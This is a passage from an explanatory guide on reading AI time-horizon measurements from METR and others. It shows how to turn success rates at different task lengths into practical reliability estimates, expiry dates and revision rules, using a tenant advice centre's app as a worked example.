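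A buyer needs to know how well one product typically does on the buyer's own work. If that work resembled the tasks OpenAI's researchers delegate, a success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours would be a better guide than the frontier's best score. For most organisations, testing the product on 50 of their own tasks would be better still.

Someone using AI where mistakes are dangerous needs to know how reliably it succeeds. Redwood expected the 90% horizon on its kind of software task to be hours or days, compared with years at 50%. METR's tasks show a similar drop. If success falls with task length as it did for Opus 4.6, a system with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have a 90% horizon of about half an hour and a 99% horizon of about half a minute. The 99% figure is extrapolated far beyond what METR can measure reliably, so it shouldn't be used as a safety limit. A hospital, for example,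 would need to test the system on the exact task enough times to rule out an unacceptable failure rate.

### Systems the public can't use yet

Public results can lag behind the most capable systems. METR publishes a model's time horizon only after the model is public and METR has an estimate it is confident in. Testing usually takes at least one to two weeks, and publication can take much longer. Companies can also have a working model well before they release it, as Google did with Gemini 4 Carbon.

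Evidence from inside a company can reduce the delay, but the company decides how much outsiders see, as Anthropic's redactions in METR's November report showed. An outsider can still use the age formula to calculate the effect of a given lead, but the length of the lead is a guess, so it should appear as a separate assumption.

The tenant's advice centre can ignore unreleased systems, because its volunteers can't use them.

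### Setting an expiry date

An estimate goes out of date when growth could have made it misleading. If the user can accept an error of up to a factor of two, METR's 27-hour figure from 20 November goes out of date after one doubling, which would take until around 10 March 2027 at the fast rate and until June at the slow rate. The earlier date is safer for anyone who doesn't know which rate applies.

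Some events, such as a new model, a correction to the original result or a change in the product, should end an estimate early. It helps to decide in advance how strong the evidence must be to justify a revision. Cotra's January forecast implied a horizon of roughly 6.5 hours for a model released in early February. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, nearly twice that, but the lower limit of its interval was 5.3 hours. A rule to revise only when the whole interval lies above the forecast value would have left the forecast unchanged. A less strict rule might have moved the median partway toward the new estimate. Either rule would be reasonable if the forecaster chose it before seeing the result.

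Using the invented test results for court rulings, the advice centre could write an entry like this:

*Claim: the free app, with web search on and no added instructions, finds a correct ruling for 52 to 71% of clear deposit enquiries. Basis: 62 correct out of 100 on 1–3 December 2026. Expected growth: 0 to 10 points a year. Prediction: an 80% chance that a fresh random set of 100 enquiries on 1 June 2027 gives between 56 and 73 correct answers. Retest early if the daily check raises an alarm, the provider announces a new model or the deposit law changes. Expires: 1 June 2027.*
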